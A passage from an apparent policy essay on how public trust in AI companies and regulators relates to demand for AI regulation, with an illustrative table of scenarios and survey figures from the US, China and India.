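|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator catches a company hiding a failed safety test | Falls | Rises | +0.25 |
| A company publishes a good independent audit | Rises | No change | −0.14 |
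| A regulator inspects every large developer and finds no problems | Rises | Rises | −0.02 |
| Reporters reveal that a regulator helped a company hide a failed test | Falls | Falls | +0.02 |

*Changes in support are in standard deviations.*

These figures are only illustrative, because the survey did not track changes in people's trust over time and its measure of trust in government partly reflected belief in government's power. Still, the table shows why the same regulator could increase demand for stricter rules by exposing a dangerous company and reduce it by certifying a safe one.

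The pattern may not hold outside the United States. In the Melbourne/KPMG survey, more than 90% of respondents in both China and India had at least moderate confidence in large technology companies. Yet among the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, agreement that AI requires regulation was strongest in China and weakest in India. Some Chinese people may trust companies because they believe the state controls them, in which case that trust would give them no reason to want fewer rules.

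This ambiguity makes higher public trust a questionable goal for safety policy. Gillespie and colleagues, whose work was funded by KPMG and the university, treat trust mainly as a way to increase acceptance and use of AI. In their survey, the high earners who were most satisfied with existing AI rules were also less likely to think AI needed regulation (54%, compared with 72% to 75% of middle and low earners). Weaker demand for new rules does little harm if the existing ones work well, but if they don't, reassuring people about them could remove some of the pressure to fix them.
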